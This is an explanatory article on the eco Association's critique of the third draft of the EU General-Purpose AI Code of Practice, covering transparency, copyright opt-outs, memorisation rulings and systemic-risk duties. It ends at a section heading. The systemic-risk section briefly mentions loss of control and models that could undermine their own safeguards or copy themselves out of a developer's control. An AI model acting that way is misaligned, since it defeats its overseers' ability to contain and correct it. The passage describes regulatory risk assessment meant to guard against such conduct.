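# eco Association's comments on the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

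## The Code of Practice and eco's part in its drafting

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook for companies that develop general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. These models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies build them into their products. A company that signs the Code can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Independent experts wrote the Code between autumn 2024 and July 2025. The AI Office, the European Commission department that supervises GPAI models, organised their work and published three drafts for comment. The German-based Association of the Internet Industry, eco, was among the organisations that responded to the third draft. It welcomed parts of the draft and objected to much of the rest, arguing mainly that the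 Code contained duties that the Act does not.

eco dates from 1995 and has offices in Cologne, Berlin and Brussels. It puts its membership at about 1,000 companies in eco's *Positionpaper on the third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Lobbyregister's *eco* (2026), the association's entry in the lobby register of the German parliament, has the exact figure of 918 for June 2026. The members include telecommunications companies, internet service providers, hardware and software suppliers, and content providers. eco spent just under €800,000 on lobbying in 2025 and employed the equivalent of five full-time staff for it. Developers of AI models do not appear in the entry as a group of their own, and the first concern in eco's paper is one that ordinary internet companies would share: that a firm which fine-tunes someone else's model (trains it further on new data) might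 find itself with a model developer's legal duties. Most of the paper's other demands, though, would ease the position of the model developers themselves.

### What the AI Act requires

The Act imposes its duties on the provider, the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market. A company that builds a product on someone else's model is a downstream provider. The Act also distinguishes the model from the AI system, which is the product or service that runs on the model, and several of eco's objections depend on that distinction.

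The official text in the European Commission's *Article 53* sets out four duties for every provider of a GPAI model. The provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, and give this to the AI Office or a national authority on request. It must give downstream providers enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits and to meet their own obligations. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including detecting and respecting rights reservations, which are rightsholders' machine-readable opt-outs from text and data mining. It must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, using a template from the AI Office. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if the models' weights, architecture and usage information are public, unless the models pose systemic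 risk.

Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. The legal definition, which accompanies the text of *Article 55*, covers risks specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of GPAI models. The risks must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and the Commission can designate other models too. Providers of such models must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against cyberattack. The Commission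 expects only a few companies to fall into this group.

These articles leave much open, including how much detail is "sufficient" in a training summary and what counts as a proper evaluation. Article 56 therefore requires the AI Office to encourage codes of practice that fill in the detail. Under Article 53, a provider may rely on such a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised European standard exists. A provider that does not follow the code has the same duties but must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them.

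*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026, and Article 56 no longer has the 2024 wording on which eco and its opponents based their arguments.

### How the experts drafted the Code

The AI Office began with a public consultation in the summer of 2024. It extended the deadline from 10 to 18 September, giving respondents seven weeks, according to the notice reproduced in COMMUNIA's (2024) reply. Four working groups followed, on transparency and copyright, systemic risk assessment, technical measures against systemic risk, and governance. Their chairs and vice-chairs, all independent experts, drafted the Code. About 1,000 stakeholders took part, including companies, academics, rightsholders and civil society groups. They could comment in writing through an online survey or speak at working-group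 meetings, and model providers also had their own workshops. Stakeholders made 354 written submissions on the first draft, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 18 September 2024 | Consultation closes |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft, with comments due by 15 January 2025 |
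| 11 March 2025 | Third draft, with comments due by 30 March |
| 10 July 2025 | Final Code |
| 2 August 2025 | The Act's duties for GPAI models begin to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | AI Office can enforce them for new models |
| 2 August 2027 | AI Office can enforce them for models already on the market |

The enforcement dates come from the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the notice that accompanied the final text. The drafting ran late, which left companies about three weeks between the final text and the start of their duties. The Commission had expected the third draft in mid-February, and *Article 56* set 2 May 2025 as the deadline for the finished Code.

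The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) describes the version on which eco commented. That draft had 18 commitments, of which two, on transparency and copyright, applied to all providers. The other 16, on safety and security, applied only to providers of models with systemic risk. The draft also introduced a Model Documentation Form (eco calls it the model card), a template for the information that providers must record.

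The legal scholar Martin Ebers objected in Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025) that no procedural rules governed the drafting, and that it took place without input from the European Parliament or oversight from the member states. His first point is sound, since Article 56 contains little detail on how the AI Office should organise the work. His second is overstated, since in late 2024 the chairs presented their work to a working group of the Parliament and to the AI Board, on which all 27 member states sit. According to the European Commission, the Board and the Commission also both confirmed the finished Code as an adequate voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance.

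### eco's paper and the joint appeal

eco dated its position paper 28 March 2025, two days before the comment period closed. The seven pages deal in turn with scope, transparency, risks, safety and copyright. eco credits the third draft with simplifications over the second, so it had evidently followed the earlier rounds, but no eco paper on either of the first two drafts has come to light.

The Lobbyregister's *Umsetzung der EU KI-Verordnung (AI Act)* (2026) gives a partial record of what else eco sent to politicians. It lists seven eco documents on implementing the AI Act, with dates, lengths and recipients but no titles. The entry for 28 March 2025 (SG2604200008) matches the position paper in date and length, and shows that eco sent it to members, parliamentary groups and committees of the Bundestag. eco registered this document late, and the entry was still missing in August 2025.

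Two other eco documents from those months could each concern the Code or another part of the AI Act, such as the choice of a German supervisory authority, which eco lists in the register as one of its interests. eco sent the first, seven pages long, to the Bundestag and the then digital ministry on 5 March 2025 (SG2504290005). It cannot be a comment on the third draft, which appeared six days later, and comments on the second draft had closed seven weeks earlier. The second document, six pages long, followed on 4 June (SG2606220052), when the experts were finishing the Code.

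eco's other public intervention came through its European umbrella organisation. On 28 May 2025, in eco's *The Future of AI in Europe* (2025), the association reported that a "broad alliance" of industry groups was calling for a much simpler Code. The full text of the appeal is EuroISPA's *Putting Simplification into Action* (2025), which EuroISPA, the European association of internet service providers, had released two days earlier. Ten associations signed it, including CCIA Europe, DOT Europe, the Business Software Alliance and the employers' confederations of Denmark and Sweden. eco was not one of them. It is a founding member of EuroISPA, which did sign, and it endorsed the appeal by publicising it. The sentence that eco presents as a quotation from the appeal, about a tool for "legal clarity and trust", does not appear there in those words, though the signatories do write that the Code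 can create legal certainty.

The signatories had four complaints about the third draft: compulsory involvement of third parties in risk assessment, complex notification and reporting rules, copyright measures outside the scope of the Act, and unclear consequences for downstream providers. All four overlap with eco's paper. Unlike eco's paper, the appeal also warns that an over-prescriptive Code would deter companies from taking part. The appeal is separate from *A Code of Practice that works for Europe* (2025), a letter that a group of European digital associations had addressed to the Commission and the member states in April.

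### May the Code go beyond the Act?

Most of what eco wrote rests on the argument that the Code must not contain requirements that go beyond the Act. eco says the Code's purpose is to specify the Act's provisions for model providers and recommend ways of fulfilling them. It argues that the Act already regulates in great depth, may burden providers with bureaucracy, and represents "a democratically agreed balance of the various interests". eco therefore concludes that anyone who wants further requirements must go through the legislative procedure. It also notes in support that the Commission has declared simplification a central aim of its term.

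The claim about burden supports eco's conclusion less than eco suggests. It is a reason to keep the Code light, but it does not legally limit what the drafters may write. Detail can also reduce a company's costs, because a provider that knows what will satisfy the AI Office has less to work out for itself. eco partly accepts this, since it praises the Model Documentation Form as a help to small companies and wants more precise rules on fine-tuning, open-source models and "harmful manipulation". The appeal to simplification has the same weakness, so the conclusion depends on the claim about democracy.

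That claim has serious support. Ebers makes a constitutional argument for it on Verfassungsblog. He expected the Commission to approve the Code through an implementing act, and the European Court of Justice has held that such acts may neither amend nor supplement the law they implement. He cites external evaluators and two copyright measures as examples of overreach, as eco does. The trade association CCIA Europe had gone further in *EU’s GPAI Code* (2024), published on the day the second draft appeared. It said that the drafters had revived ideas, including mandatory third-party assessment, that lawmakers had explicitly rejected when they negotiated the Act. If that is right, it is a stronger objection than eco's, because legislators are much less likely to have meant to leave a matter to a code if they rejected it than if the law is merely silent on it.

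Ebers argues that the Code, though voluntary, will in practice shape how the Commission interprets and enforces the Act, whether or not a provider signs. This is plausible, since the Commission also assesses the alternatives that non-signatories propose. But he goes too far in writing that adherence to the Code brings a presumption of conformity, because Article 53 attaches that presumption to harmonised standards.

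Article 56 itself poses a bigger difficulty for eco. As Mishcon de Reya's *Article 56 Codes of Practice* reproduces it, codes should cover "at least" the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. The listed topics include the adequate level of detail for the training summary, the type and nature of the systemic risks, and the "measures, procedures and modalities" for assessing and managing them. A code that did not just repeat the statute would have to add details missing from Articles 53 and 55, such as a deadline in working days or a field in a form. A measure's absence from the Act therefore cannot prove that the measure exceeds it. The
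 relevant test is whether the measure is a way of carrying out an existing duty or is itself a new duty. eco often applies the cruder test of whether the Act mentions the measure, as when it asks the drafters to delete a clause on search engines because the Act "does not mention this".

The third draft also drew the opposite complaint. On 25 March 2025, three days before eco's paper, eight of the Act's negotiators wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. Seven were current or former members of the European Parliament, led by Brando Benifei, and the eighth was Carme Artigas, who had negotiated for the member states under the Spanish presidency. *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn* (Meyer, 2025) describes the change they opposed. The first draft required companies to assess large-scale disinformation and large-scale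 discrimination as systemic risks. The second kept discrimination but replaced disinformation with large-scale manipulation that endangers fundamental rights or democratic values. The third moved risks to democratic processes and fundamental rights to a list "for potential consideration". The negotiators argued that the Act makes assessing these risks compulsory and that a code may not narrow what the legislature agreed. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), from civil society groups, also objects to the change and adds that the draft downgraded the risks of child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images in the same way.

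The negotiators and eco both hold that the Act is a democratic settlement, which the drafters of a code have no authority to change. The negotiators object to the draft taking things out of the Act, whereas eco objects only to additions. Its paper insists on strict alignment with the Act but calls the draft's narrowing of risks "commendable". The Act limits systemic risk to risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of a model, which supports the drafters' focus on capabilities and eco's approval of it. But the definition also names fundamental rights and society as a whole, and recital 110 expressly mentions democratic processes and discrimination. It is hard to see how a provider could treat those risks as optional without departing from the balance that eco says it wants to protect. Benifei was more satisfied with the result in July. He told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals,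 that the lawmakers had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, and that model providers had also won important concessions.

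## Transparency and copyright: the rules for all providers

eco broadly approved of the third draft's commitment on transparency, though it wanted parts of it cut. It disagreed with far more of the commitment on copyright.

### The Model Documentation Form

*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Section* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) adds a form that covers a model's size and architecture, licence, intended uses, training process, data, computing power and energy use. Tick-boxes show whether each item goes to the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. Downstream providers receive their items without asking, but the authorities must request theirs, state a legal basis and purpose, and limit the request to what is strictly necessary.

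The eco Association praised the form as a help to small companies and welcomed its word limits as a sign that short descriptions would be enough. The limits are recommended lengths rather than requirements, ranging from 20 words on the model's architecture to 300 on how the provider obtained its data. The final form doubled the recommended length for the training process from 200 words to 400.

eco's main objection was that the form asked for too much about training data, "particularly with regard to the sub-categories of data used and the websites utilised". It feared that the answers could expose business secrets, and that a detailed breakdown could help attackers find weaknesses in a model. But the third draft's form has no field for websites. It asks what type of data the provider used, where it came from (web crawling, licensed data, user data and so on), how much there was, and how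 the provider selected and cleaned it.

A list of websites was under discussion for a different document, the public summary of training content, whose template the European Commission was preparing separately from the Code. COMMUNIA's *3rd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the proposal at the time, under which providers would have named the top 10% of the internet domains they had scraped. Model providers opposed naming any domains, while rightsholders and civil society groups wanted the complete list. eco seems to have confused the two documents, and it does so again in its copyright section, where it complains of "very granular" disclosure duties that the draft's copyright measures do not contain.

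eco was on firmer ground in asking that downstream providers get only what they need, since a company that builds on a model may also compete with the firm that made it. The final form, in Oliver and Bommasani (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter*, goes some way to meet this. Downstream providers learn the type and origin of the data and how the provider cleaned it, but not how much there was, how the provider selected it or how the training worked. National authorities get rounder figures than the AI Office for data volume and computing power, a distinction that the third draft did not make. The authorities must also keep what they receive confidential and secure, which answers much of the worry about attackers. In one respect the final text is harder on providers: they must normally answer a downstream provider's request for further information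 within 14 days, where the draft had said "in a timely manner".

eco also questioned the need for a description of the system architecture. That item applied only to models with systemic risk, which eco does not mention, and its wording comes from Annex XI of the Act, the list of what technical documentation must contain. The drafters could not have dropped the duty without falling short of the Act. They moved it to the safety and security chapter, so most providers no longer meet it in the form.

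### Energy use and record-keeping

The eco Association gives energy reporting as an example of an information duty that goes beyond the Act, and says that providers struggle to measure the energy used in inference (running a finished model). However, Annex XI of the Act expressly includes the model's known or estimated energy consumption, and a provider that does not know the figure may base it on the computing resources used. Under the third draft, providers would have reported energy in megawatt-hours only for training. For inference, they would have reported the number of floating-point operations needed for a task they describe, such as generating 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) on stated hardware, rather than the electricity used.

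The association could have argued more narrowly that the Annex covers only training energy, since it does not mention inference and lists energy among details of how the provider developed the model. A footnote in the final form, however, includes inference in the "energy consumption of the model". Providers need to report only the computation used for inference, because the energy depends on more than the model itself. The form also lets a provider enter "N/A" for training energy if a hardware or computing supplier has not given it the information needed for an estimate.

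According to eco, providers would have to retain the form's information for ten years after the "shutdown" of a model, which it calls disproportionate to the benefit. Its description is roughly accurate, but the draft would have had providers keep superseded versions of the documentation until ten years after the model's withdrawal from the market. A model can leave the market and still run for existing customers, so the ten years could start earlier than eco implies.

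eco wanted the duty to keep old documentation deleted, but the final Code shortened it instead. Long retention can help when harm comes to light years after a model's release, because an investigator then needs the documentation as it stood at the time. Storing old versions of a form also costs little. But the draft counted the ten years from the model's withdrawal, which was hard to justify because Article 54 of the Act requires the EU representatives of foreign providers to keep technical documentation for ten years from the model's placing on the market. The final Code counts from that date too. For a model launched in 2026 and withdrawn in 2031, the duty would have lasted until 2041 under the draft and now ends in 2036.

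### The opt-out and robots.txt

According to Slaughter and May's *Mining the copyright chapter of the GPAI Code*, the Code came out two months late partly because it was hard to get both AI developers and the creative industries comfortable with the copyright rules.

The rules build on Article 4 of the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive. It allows anyone to copy works for text and data mining, which means automated analysis of digital material to find patterns and other information. Two conditions apply. The person mining must have lawful access to the work, and the rightsholder must not have reserved the right "in an appropriate manner", such as by machine-readable means for material online. Silence therefore counts as permission. (eco's paper places the opt-out in Article 5, but it is in Article 4(3).)

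In July 2025, Verfassungsblog (2025) described an open debate over whether the exception covers the training of generative AI at all. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the EU's Court of Justice, has since concluded that it generally does. The Court's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) summarises his opinion of 3 November 2026 in a case that the Hungarian publisher Like Company brought against Google. The opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule. Szpunar also considered the training questions hypothetical, because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles, and he warns in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) that his views on such questions are sometimes provisional. If the Court agrees with him, the opt-out will be rightsholders' main legal means of keeping lawfully accessible works out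 of training in the EU, and the criteria for a valid opt-out will matter a great deal.

The usual method is robots.txt, a text file that a website's operator places at a standard address on the site. A compliant crawler reads the file first and skips the pages it marks as off limits. The file can give different crawlers different instructions, so a newspaper can allow a search engine's crawler and exclude an AI company's. It does not block access, so it works only if crawlers follow it.

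*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, Copyright Section*, by Peukert and Castets-Renard, required signatories to use crawlers that follow robots.txt, but only to make "best efforts" to follow other machine-readable methods. eco argued that robots.txt worked well and that model providers widely accepted it. It said other protocols should become binding only "in dialogue with the providers of models". The draft already came close to this, because a protocol qualified only if it came from a cross-industry standards process or from EU-level discussions that included AI providers.

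Rightsholders' first problem with robots.txt is that a website's operator controls the file, while the rights in a song or film usually belong to someone else. A composer whose music is on YouTube, for example, cannot edit YouTube's robots.txt. The file also covers web addresses rather than works, so it has no effect on a copy that turns up on another site, whereas metadata embedded in the work can travel with it. These criticisms rest on the view that copyright normally requires permission first, so a company relying on an exception should have to look for the owner's objection in whatever reasonable form the owner has made it. The principle of prior permission also appears in the recitals to the final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Copyright Chapter* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025), which describe EU copyright law as "based on prior consent save where an exception or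 limitation applies".

COMMUNIA, which campaigns for users' rights and the public domain, often disagrees with rightsholders but sided with them here. It pointed out that robots.txt was not designed for opting out of text and data mining. The drafting chairs had replied that the Code could impose a full duty only where an international standard existed. COMMUNIA found this unconvincing because neither the directive nor the AI Act contains such a condition.

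This is also a problem for eco, which insists that the Code should match the law. The directive protects any appropriate reservation, so a Code that recognised only robots.txt would give rightsholders less protection than the directive does. Szpunar's opinion partly supports eco. According to *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026), Szpunar accepts robots.txt as a common way to opt out, but thinks that even website terms could suffice if current crawlers can reliably interpret them.

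The final Code went against eco by dropping "best efforts" and requiring signatories to "identify and comply with" other protocols. These protocols must either come from an international or European standards body, or be technically workable, widely used and broadly agreed in talks that include AI providers. The second route includes the dialogue eco wanted, but signatories must follow a formal standard even without it. COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) welcomed the change but regretted that the final text left out "all public disclosure commitments", which is too strong a claim. Publishing a summary of the copyright policy remains optional, but signatories do commit to making public which crawlers they use and how they comply with opt-outs.

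eco also wanted the drafters to delete the clause on search engines. In its account, the Code "stipulates" that an opt-out must not make works harder to find in search results. The draft was milder: it "encouraged" signatories that run a search engine to take appropriate measures to that end. The clause has an obvious purpose, since a publisher that expects to lose search traffic by opting out of AI training is not really free to opt out. eco is right that the Act is silent on search rankings, but a recommendation imposes no duty that could exceed it. The final Code keeps the encouragement and narrows it, so that it concerns only direct adverse effects on the indexing of the content.

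### Memorisation and infringing output

The third draft also required signatories to make "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of a model memorising protected works so thoroughly that it "repeatedly" produced infringing output. It required them to prohibit infringing uses in their terms, unless they released the model under an open-source licence. eco objected that the Act contains no such duty, that training data "is not retained", and that protected works generally arise in AI systems and not in models.

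The first argument is weak because Article 53 requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law as a whole, and mentions opt-outs only as one part of that. A provider whose model reproduces whole songs has a copyright problem, and a measure to prevent this is a natural part of such a policy.

The eco Association is right that a language model does not store its training data as a library stores books. Training adjusts billions of numerical values, and most individual texts cannot be recovered from them, but some can. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of verbatim passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including some that appeared in only one training document. Verfassungsblog also notes that models can reproduce exact training content when prompted.

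GEMA, the German collecting society for music, won a case against OpenAI in November 2025 over the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. The Munich Regional Court held that the model contained the lyrics and that this amounted to copying. It refused to apply the text and data mining exception because it ruled that storing a work goes beyond analysing it. It also held OpenAI, rather than the users who typed the prompts, responsible for the output.

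GEMA won again on 31 July 2026, against the American music generator Suno. According to Conventus Law, the same Munich court found that Suno had infringed the rights in six compositions in four ways, including "reproduction through memorisation in the model in Germany". The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards some detail but still contains the work. It adds that the ruling contradicts a British court's decision in Getty Images' case against Stability AI. Both Munich rulings are first-instance decisions about a handful of songs, and well-known songs are more likely than most texts to be memorised because copies of them appear across the web. The rulings therefore do not show that a model contains everything in its training data, but they do rule out eco's blanket statement as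 a reason for deleting the clause.

eco's own later paper weakens the statement further. In eco's *Stellungnahme zum Fragenkatalog der Bund-Länder-Arbeitsgruppe „KI und Urheberrecht“* (2026), the association says that a finished model allows no reconstruction of its training data. A few lines later it argues that individual rightsholders have no claim to payment "as long as overfitting is prevented" and plagiarism avoided. Overfitting means that a model fits its training examples too closely, and it can lead to memorisation. Preventing it is roughly what the third draft had asked providers to do.

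eco's argument about systems has more to it. A model is only one part of a chatbot, and the company that runs the chatbot can filter answers or add material from the web. In the Google case, which concerns a chatbot that retrieves news articles as it answers, Szpunar would hold the chatbot's provider responsible if such uses are inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible and effective countermeasures. But only the model's developer chooses the training data and can remove duplicates from it, and a downstream provider often cannot even see that data. Moving the duty would also have brought back an idea that eco's own side had disliked. COMMUNIA recalls that AI model providers and civil society groups both heavily criticised an early proposal for downstream compliance measures. COMMUNIA's concern was that such measures would in effect require output filters, with risks to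 fundamental rights. It therefore welcomed the third draft's focus on memorisation, the very wording that eco wanted removed.

The final Code dropped that wording. COMMUNIA reports that the chair had doubts about it because memorisation is a technical term with no legal definition. The final Code commits signatories to "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" that prevent their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing manner. This duty is hardly lighter, since providers must now aim to prevent infringing output rather than just reduce the risk of it, and the commitment no longer includes the word "repeatedly". It still applies to the model's provider, whether or not that company also builds the final product. Open-source providers, whom the draft had exempted from prohibiting infringing uses, must now tell users in the model's documentation that such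 uses are prohibited.

A provider could satisfy the new wording by stopping memorised songs from appearing in answers, but that may not be enough in Germany, because the Munich court treats their presence in the model as an infringement in itself. Signatories cannot rely on the Code in such a dispute, because the chapter says that following it "does not constitute compliance" with copyright law.

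### Training outside the EU

eco wanted the Code to say that EU law "does not apply to the training of models outside the Union". As a statement about copyright, this is largely correct. Copyright is territorial, and the law of the country where the copying takes place normally governs it. The Munich court took this approach with Suno's training in the United States, to which it applied American law. That did not help Suno, since the court rejected its defence of fair use, the American doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying.

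The AI Act, however, ties its copyright duty to the sale of the model in the EU, not to the copying. Recital 106 says that any provider placing a GPAI model on the EU market should have a copyright policy, wherever the copying for training took place, so that no provider gains an advantage in the EU by applying lower copyright standards than the EU's. A recital cannot create a duty on its own, but Article 53 contains no exception for foreign training, and the recital makes it very difficult to infer one.

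eco's clarification would therefore have contradicted the Act's stated purpose. It would also have worked against eco's wish to keep training in Europe attractive. By eco's own later account, Europe lags well behind the United States and China in building large models, so an exemption for foreign training would have benefited mainly the competitors of European developers. The final Code contains no such exemption. It covers every model that a signatory places on the EU market, and separately reminds signatories to check national copyright law before any relevant act on a member state's territory.

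eco made the same territorial argument about data that a provider obtains from others. The third draft asked signatories to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the crawlers that had collected such data obeyed robots.txt, without requiring them to check individual works. The final Code drops this measure. Territory does not seem to have been the reason, as COMMUNIA reports that the chair mentioned criticism from all categories of stakeholders. Copyright law still applies to the data, but a signatory no longer has a specific commitment under the Code to ask how a supplier collected it. For COMMUNIA this left a known gap open, because it had already objected that the opt-out measures covered only material gathered by web crawling.

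### eco's statement of February 2026

eco returned to the subject on 26 February 2026, when it answered a questionnaire from a working group of the German federal and state governments on AI and copyright. Asked about the Code, eco criticised the "current draft" for measures going "far beyond" the scope of the AI Act and said that it created new law in practice. There was no current draft by then, because the final Code had been out for more than seven months. eco's answer identifies no particular measure and mentions none of the changes made after the third draft, including the removal of the third-party data clause it had opposed. It reads like the 2025 criticism carried forward, and so gives little indication of what eco thinks of the final text.

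In the rest of the statement, eco wants to keep Article 4 and its opt-out as they are. It rejects a new exclusive right over AI uses and a statutory claim to payment, and prefers voluntary licensing deals between media companies and AI developers. eco writes in one sentence that the focus should be on an "opt-in system", but this is almost certainly an editing slip, because it argues against opt-in at length later in the same answer.

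eco also opposed extending press publishers' rights to chatbots that retrieve articles from the web, on the ground that such systems process facts and produce new content. Szpunar's opinion later agreed that facts are free for anyone to use. He nevertheless found that a chatbot can infringe publishers' rights if it gets around a paywall, or if its answer follows an article's wording so closely that the reader no longer needs the original.

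## Systemic risk: testing, deadlines and who is responsible

*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) set out steps for providers of models with systemic risk. A provider would first write a Safety and Security Framework explaining how it measures each risk and what level is unacceptable. In one of the draft's examples, cyberattack risk becomes unacceptable when a model can fully automate attacks at the scale of a state's cyber organisation, at no greater cost than human experts. The provider would then identify each model's risks, test for them, add safeguards and decide whether to proceed. By release, it would give the AI Office a Model Report with the results and its reasons for proceeding.

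The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) keeps this sequence but merges the draft's 16 safety and security commitments into 10. The draft set a minimum level of cybersecurity, taken from a scale by the think tank RAND. The final Code instead lets each provider define its own security goal, as long as it covers at least insiders and non-state attackers.

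eco approved of the draft's focus on high-impact capabilities and its shorter list of risks. Four risks were compulsory for every provider in the group: cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over a model. Providers had to assess others, such as discrimination, only if they could reasonably foresee that their model would pose them and if the risks were specific to its high-impact capabilities. The drafters explained that some of the risks they had moved were serious, but that other laws, including the Act's own rules on AI systems, dealt with them better.

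The final Code keeps the four compulsory risks but partly reverses the narrowing. Providers must now list possible risks under five headings, including fundamental rights and society as a whole, and must draw on examples such as discrimination, harm to democratic processes and child sexual abuse material. They still decide for themselves which of the listed risks are systemic, so they must consider these risks but do not always have to act on them.

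### Manipulation, and the line between model and system

eco found the definition of harmful manipulation too broad, though it did not say which words it would change. The main part of the definition was fairly contained. It covered distorting people's behaviour so that they take decisions they would not otherwise have taken, in a way likely to cause significant harm on a large scale. The trouble lay in a sentence that the drafters added "as a guide". Under it, the risk existed unless the provider could rule out, without reasonable doubt, that an AI system built on the model could use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. Hardly any provider could prove that about a capable language model, so eco had good reason to complain.

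The final Code drops the guide. It defines the risk as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting either large groups of people or those who make especially important decisions. This definition covers a narrower range of targets, but it is also wider because it adds beliefs and no longer mentions significant harm. The Act's definition of systemic risk, which requires a significant impact on the EU market, still applies.

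eco's larger objection was that manipulation usually arises in AI systems. A model's provider cannot foresee every use, it argued, so responsibility should move to the system level where possible. There is something in this. Whether a chatbot manipulates people depends partly on the instructions its operator gives it, what it knows about the user and whom the operator wants to influence. The Act also has separate rules against manipulative AI systems, to which the draft's definition referred.

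Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued the opposite in her response to the draft. She described GPAI models as "the engines powering countless downstream applications" and compared the Code to safety standards for car engines, which save regulators from certifying each vehicle separately. The comparison works well for a dangerous ability that every product inherits from the model, such as finding flaws in software, but less well for manipulation, where the product matters more. Even there, only the model's developer can change how the model behaves, for instance by training it to refuse certain requests.

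Article 55 of the Act largely settles the dispute by making the model's provider responsible for assessing and mitigating systemic risks that may stem from its "use", as well as from its development and sale. The Code explains the duties of model providers, and downstream companies do not sign up to its safety commitments merely by building on a model. Moving manipulation to the system level would therefore have removed it from the Code without giving anyone else a new duty.

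eco also overstated what the draft expected. Providers had to consider "reasonably foreseeable" ways of building the model into a system, and to bring the risk down to an acceptable level, which is less than foreseeing every use and eliminating all risk. If they could not see how customers used the model, they had to make their best efforts to find out. The drafters had already dropped a rule from the second draft that would have made them collect this information through their licences.

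The final Code keeps the same division of responsibility. Under its recitals, the safety chapter applies to providers of models and not to AI systems, but risk assessment should take account of foreseeable system designs and other software. Evaluators must test the model with the kind of tools it will have in planned products. A provider that runs its own chatbot must also monitor the model in that chatbot after release.

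### Deadlines

The draft required providers to review whether their Framework was still adequate at least every 12 months, and sooner if circumstances changed materially. eco called it impractical to submit this assessment to the AI Office within five working days. It did not mention that the five days began only when the assessment was "confirmed", meaning that the company had completed its internal approvals and only had to send the finished document. eco also traced the assessment to Article 55, but no such document appears there. The drafters had devised it themselves, and eco could have objected to that, since it was worried about duties beyond the Act.

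eco made a stronger objection to a second document, the model-specific adequacy assessment. It could not see why providers should report before development had ended. Providers had to notify the AI Office once they knew a model would cross the Act's computing threshold, which could be before training began. Within four weeks of that notice, they would have had to submit a description of their development methods, forecasts of the model's capabilities, the risks identified so far and plans for dealing with them.

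One reason for an early assessment is that some risks arise during development. Thieves can steal an unfinished model, and the draft also mentions models that could undermine their own safeguards or copy themselves out of the company's control. A report at the end of development would come too late for those risks. That early, though, a provider would have had little to submit beyond plans and forecasts, and it would have had to repeat much of the same material in the Model Report. The drafters expected to streamline the process further, and they removed this assessment from the final Code.

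| Document for the AI Office | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Within five business days of a confirmed update | Within five business days of confirmation, for the first version and updates |
| Review of the Framework | Within five business days of confirmation | No separate submission |
| Model-specific adequacy assessment | Within four weeks of notifying the AI Office about the model | Dropped |
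| Model Report | By release | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
| Updated Model Report | Within five business days of confirmation | The same, and at least every six months for a provider's most capable models |

Providers get the extra 15 days for the Model Report only if the AI Office considers them to be acting in good faith. The six-monthly update is a new burden, since the third draft required updates only after a material change. No update is needed if the model's capabilities and behaviour have stayed the same, a more capable model will replace it within a month, or it is no riskier than a model already assessed as safe.

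eco left alone the deadlines for reporting serious incidents, which are harder to meet because they start when a provider learns that its model was involved. Under the final Code, the first report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

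### Who is qualified to evaluate a model

eco feared that small companies would struggle to staff their evaluation teams if members needed, for instance, a PhD. The draft did not require one. Measure II.4.11 called for several team members who each met at least one of three conditions. The first was relevant research or engineering experience, for which a PhD was one possible proof, alongside recognised publications or equivalent contributions. The others were having designed a published, peer-reviewed or widely used evaluation of the risk in question, and having worked for at least three years in a directly relevant field.

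The rule would also have applied to very few small companies, and would have been irrelevant to most of eco's smaller members. The draft counted a company as small or medium-sized if it had fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover below €50 million or a balance sheet below €43 million. Training a model with systemic risk usually costs more than such a company can afford, though a well-funded start-up with little revenue could afford it and still meet the definition.

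The final Code now treats the qualifications as only "indicative", and in a new field, studying the subject can replace three years of work experience. Small providers may also give less detail in their Model Reports.

### Must outsiders test the model?

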